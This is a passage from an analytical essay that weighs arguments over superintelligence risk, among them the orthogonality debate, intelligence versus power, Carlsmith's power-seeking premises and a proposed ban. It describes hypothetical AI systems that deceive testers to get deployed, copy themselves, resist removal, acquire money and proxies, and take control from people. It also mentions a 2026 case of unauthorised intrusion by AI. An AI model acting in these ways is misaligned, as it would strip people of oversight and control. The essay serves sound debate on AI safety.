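Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the machine surpasses us at thinking about goals too. People sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them, so it is no longer obvious that a superintelligence could keep a goal no matter what the goal was. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it isn't clear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo has plenty of it but considers only the board. To become a threat, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

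In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider the idea but needn't accept it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine judges everything by how many games it will win, then for that machine it is false that anything matters more. It would also judge a new goal by its present one. If asked whether it should protect ecosystems instead, a machine that maximises paperclips would work out which goal leads to more paperclips.

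A machine built to maximize paperclips might still change its goal under pressure. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. In return, the stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine accepts because the deal leads to more paperclips than refusing would. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) rejects the claim that nearly every goal is compatible with nearly every level of intelligence in *any* environment, using cases that depend on the machine's surroundings. The weaker claim, that each combination is possible in some environment, still stands. People can't take much comfort from this, because only someone stronger than the machine could make the deal in the example.

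Häggström's reply defeats the charge that the argument confuses two senses of intelligence. Someone can know every rule of a religion and predict what its followers will do without following it, and a machine could know human ethics in the same way. Müller and Cannon's own comparison also supports him. They contrast a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general considers much more than the soldier does, but still makes every change of plan in order to win.

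The reply describes real machines less well, because it depends on the assumption that an agent has a single fixed goal. People don't seem to have one, and nobody has shown that today's AI systems do. Häggström also concedes that the assumption becomes somewhat circular if moral truths could change what a machine wants.

Moral truths would protect us, he points out, only if they exist objectively, any intelligent enough agent can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. If each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight. The true morality would also have to favour keeping us alive. If it required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might turn all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which people would keep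 the Milky Way while the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure.

Bostrom's thesis could be true even if all fully rational beings were moral, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking some other part of rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

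*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another argument against separating intelligence from values. Organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish, so values shape evolved intelligence from the start. The paper therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This is a good argument against expecting a mind to be given one arbitrary goal after its intelligence has developed, but it doesn't show that the mind's values would be good for us. Values also shape a shark's intelligence, and a machine that learned by competing with other machines might value winning above all.

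So high intelligence guarantees neither kindness nor hostility. Good's condition was that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile. Its makers would have to achieve that themselves, because they couldn't count on the machine's intelligence to make it docile.

### From intelligence to power

People often argue that intelligence brings power by pointing out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are stronger. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence apparently brings this kind of power only when combined with something else, such as language, tools or a culture that stores what each generation learns. People will also have an influence over AI that chimpanzees never had over human evolution, because people will decide a great deal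 about how they build and use it.

The distinction between intelligence and power is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans get most of theirs from technology. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but could not have moved a mountain or reached the Moon. On this view, the important decision is how much power to give AI systems, and people can limit that power by restricting what a system has access to, monitoring it and keeping ways to override it. They also expect AI to spread slowly through fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Genewein and colleagues mention Narayanan and Kapoor's view as an alternative to the prospect of radical change.

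The physical world also imposes limits. Some experiments have to run in real time, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and moving matter takes time and energy. However intelligent the planner, a container ship needs about a month to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam, and putting a tonne of equipment into low orbit takes at least 30 billion joules, or some 8,500 kilowatt-hours. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be sure it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots.

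These limits protect us only partly, because they apply to people too. If both sides in a war have to wait a month for supplies, the side with the better plan keeps its advantage. The limits hardly affect actions that involve only information, such as breaking into a computer, moving money or persuading somebody. Taking control away from humans might also require far less than curing ageing would. The limits do make a sudden takeover less plausible if it depends on new factories or untested weapons, and the delays would give people time to notice.

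Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people would lose anyway. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody chooses the goals that result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet produced people who invented contraception and zero-calorie sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence trained by anything like current methods to have goals incompatible with our survival. They don't claim to know how it would win, and they compare us to an Aztec soldier who sees Spanish ships arrive and can't guess what a gun does. The machine wouldn't need a body at first, because it could earn money online and pay people to act for it.

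Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies when he conquered the Aztecs, and smallpox killed much of the population during the war, so superior weapons only partly explain his victory. A machine might also depend on allies, and people could refuse to help it. But the conquest shows that a newcomer can gain power by exploiting divisions among those already there.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski ridiculed the whole line of thought in a 2016 talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He began by setting out six premises:

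- thinking minds exist;
- brains are ordinary matter;
- many other kinds of mind are possible;
- computers can still get much faster;
- an artificial mind would work at a computer's pace;
- it would want to improve itself.

He accepted that there is no obvious reason for the limit of intelligence to be near the human level. The smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as a person, and he called this an empirical question that nobody can answer yet.

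Cegłowski then disputed the idea that greater intelligence brings power. Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier by outsmarting it. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus and failed to defeat them. The cleverest of Cegłowski's roommates did very little with his gifts, so a brilliant machine might not be ambitious either. Cegłowski also thought that a complex mind would probably have complex motives, which makes a single-minded paperclip maximiser unlikely, and that no machine could advance technology alone, because technology depends on an entire economy.

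The animal examples are weaker evidence than they seem. One person may fail to catch one cat, but people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. Hunters paid by bounty later killed far more emus than the soldiers had. In both cases humans prevailed once they relied on organisation and tools rather than individual cleverness, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of power. The lazy roommate example fairly illustrates that ability and ambition are separate, as the orthogonality thesis also implies. But companies want AI systems that finish difficult jobs, so they are unlikely to sell many that don't try. The point about the economy is the strongest, because a machine that needs power stations, chip factories and spare parts can't safely get rid of the people who run them until it has replacements.

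Hanson doubts that a single project could pull far ahead. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports his view that intelligence is the ability to do many tasks well using many separate parts, so there is no single place to improve it. Bostrom admits that rival superintelligences would complicate his argument about resources, because others might already have taken whatever a newcomer sought. Rivals might therefore keep any one machine from taking over, but they would not necessarily protect people. People could lose influence to the machines as a group, as small shops can lose customers to several competing supermarkets.

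A world chess champion beats a club player from the normal starting position, but would lose with only a king and pawns. A machine more intelligent than people would have a similar handicap if people kept control of resources such as power stations, data centres and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares think the machine's advantage in skill would be so large that the handicap wouldn't matter, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep that control. At present people control most of these resources, so a machine would need a very large advantage in skill to prevail. It would need a much smaller one if people had already handed over control because the machine ran things better.

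### Danger without a vast mind

Carlsmith's argument for risk doesn't require superintelligence, a machine that equals humans at everything, or a fast explosion of intelligence. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Their model is accurate enough for them to work out what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks the third property because its model contains only the board.

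The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) building such systems becomes possible and affordable; (2) people have strong incentives to build and use them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to use; (4) some systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe.

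In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He called these numbers rough and unstable. He gave about 65% to the first premise, that people could build such systems, so his original total implies about 8% for the other five together if the first is true. Most of his doubt was therefore about what would follow once such systems were feasible.

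He explains why people might use systems they don't fully trust by imagining that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about people and would take power if that got them more food. Then a pandemic breaks out, or a rival country starts using its own chimpanzees, and it becomes very hard to resist using them. Each decision to use them may be reasonable for whoever makes it, because the benefit is large and the added risk small. But the risks add up, and much of the harm would fall on others. If 200 organisations each took an independent 1% risk of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 87%.

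Carlsmith distinguishes this danger from ordinary accidents. A planning system might copy itself to computers around the world and work against attempts to remove it, whereas nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't try to spread or resist cleanup. The system could also behave well during tests because it understood that doing so would get it put into use. An adult can easily spot a child's lies but not those of someone much cleverer, so experience with weak systems may make deception seem easier to catch in strong ones than it is.

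A large number of AI systems could make up for a lack of brilliance in each one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that another ten years of growth at the present rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that people can run today, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of humans. Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. More capable systems may need more compute, which would reduce the number of copies.

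A million copies of a human-level system working around the clock would put in as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks. Copies with the same goals might also have no disagreements among themselves, whereas a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey. But the copies would share the same weaknesses, so one successful defence could work against all of them.

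In 2026, AI systems well short of superintelligence entered the computers of outside organisations without authorization. Carlsmith expects people to correct many such failures, because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when they will be caught.

The kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes would add different risks to those that human-level systems already bring.

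| Kind of mind | Risks that depend on it | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | It acts before people can react, for example by finding and using flaws in computer networks within minutes | Experiments, shipping and construction, which run in real time |
| Collective | It takes over so many jobs that people can't manage without it, or works in too many places for anyone to shut it down | The supply of chips and electricity; weaknesses that all copies share |
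| Better in kind | It makes plans, deceptions or weapons that nobody foresees or recognises, and people can't check its advice | Missing information, chaotic systems, and its need for materials and equipment |
| Merely human-level | Fraud, hacking and sabotage; abuse of whatever authority people give it; a much larger threat if there are many copies | People can understand what it does, and can often stop it |

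Only the third row requires thinking better than ours in kind, which is the form of superintelligence least certain to be possible. Someone who agrees with Deutsch that no mind can understand more than we can should be less afraid of incomprehensible plans, but has no reason to dismiss the other three rows.

### A ban under uncertainty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

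The Statement would bar anyone from building superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it, without claiming that superintelligence is likely or that it would kill us. Häggström reasons in a similar way about moral truths. They might make a superintelligence benevolent, but as long as we aren't sure of this, the possibility lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. He put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

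A critic writing in the online magazine Persuasion opposes a similar proposal, Andrea Miotti's call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The critic argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that self-improvement levels off, as nearly all processes do. The critic also finds it much more plausible that AI would save humanity than destroy it, and adds that a ban could lead to deaths because AI might help to design vaccines, deflect asteroids or prevent famines. Instead of a ban, the critic supports standards, testing and approval for the more powerful systems.

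The difficulty of measuring intelligence is a problem for anyone drafting a ban, because a law needs a threshold. Regulators would probably have to use something they can measure, such as the computing power used in training or success at particular dangerous tasks. But this difficulty doesn't make the machines safe, since a system can disable a power grid whether or not anyone can give it an intelligence score. The claim that improvement levels off isn't very reassuring either without some idea of where that happens. Bengio signed the Statement in 2025, ten years after he suggested, as Brundage reports, that growing complexity might stop machines at about our own level, though with faster access to knowledge.

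The critic's best argument is the comparison of benefits and harms, but human extinction would be permanent, whereas governments can lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake. People will still have died in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. A ban limited to superintelligence would also leave people free to use lesser systems for much of the work on vaccines and asteroids.

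The Statement's first condition may be very hard to meet. Scientists could test weaker systems, but good results wouldn't settle the matter if a superintelligence might behave differently. Testing a superintelligence would mean building one. The prohibition could then last indefinitely. Its supporters might accept this, but someone who thinks the danger is remote would see it as giving up enormous benefits for very little. And if Carlsmith is right that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, even a fully effective ban on superintelligence would leave people free to build systems that could take power from them.
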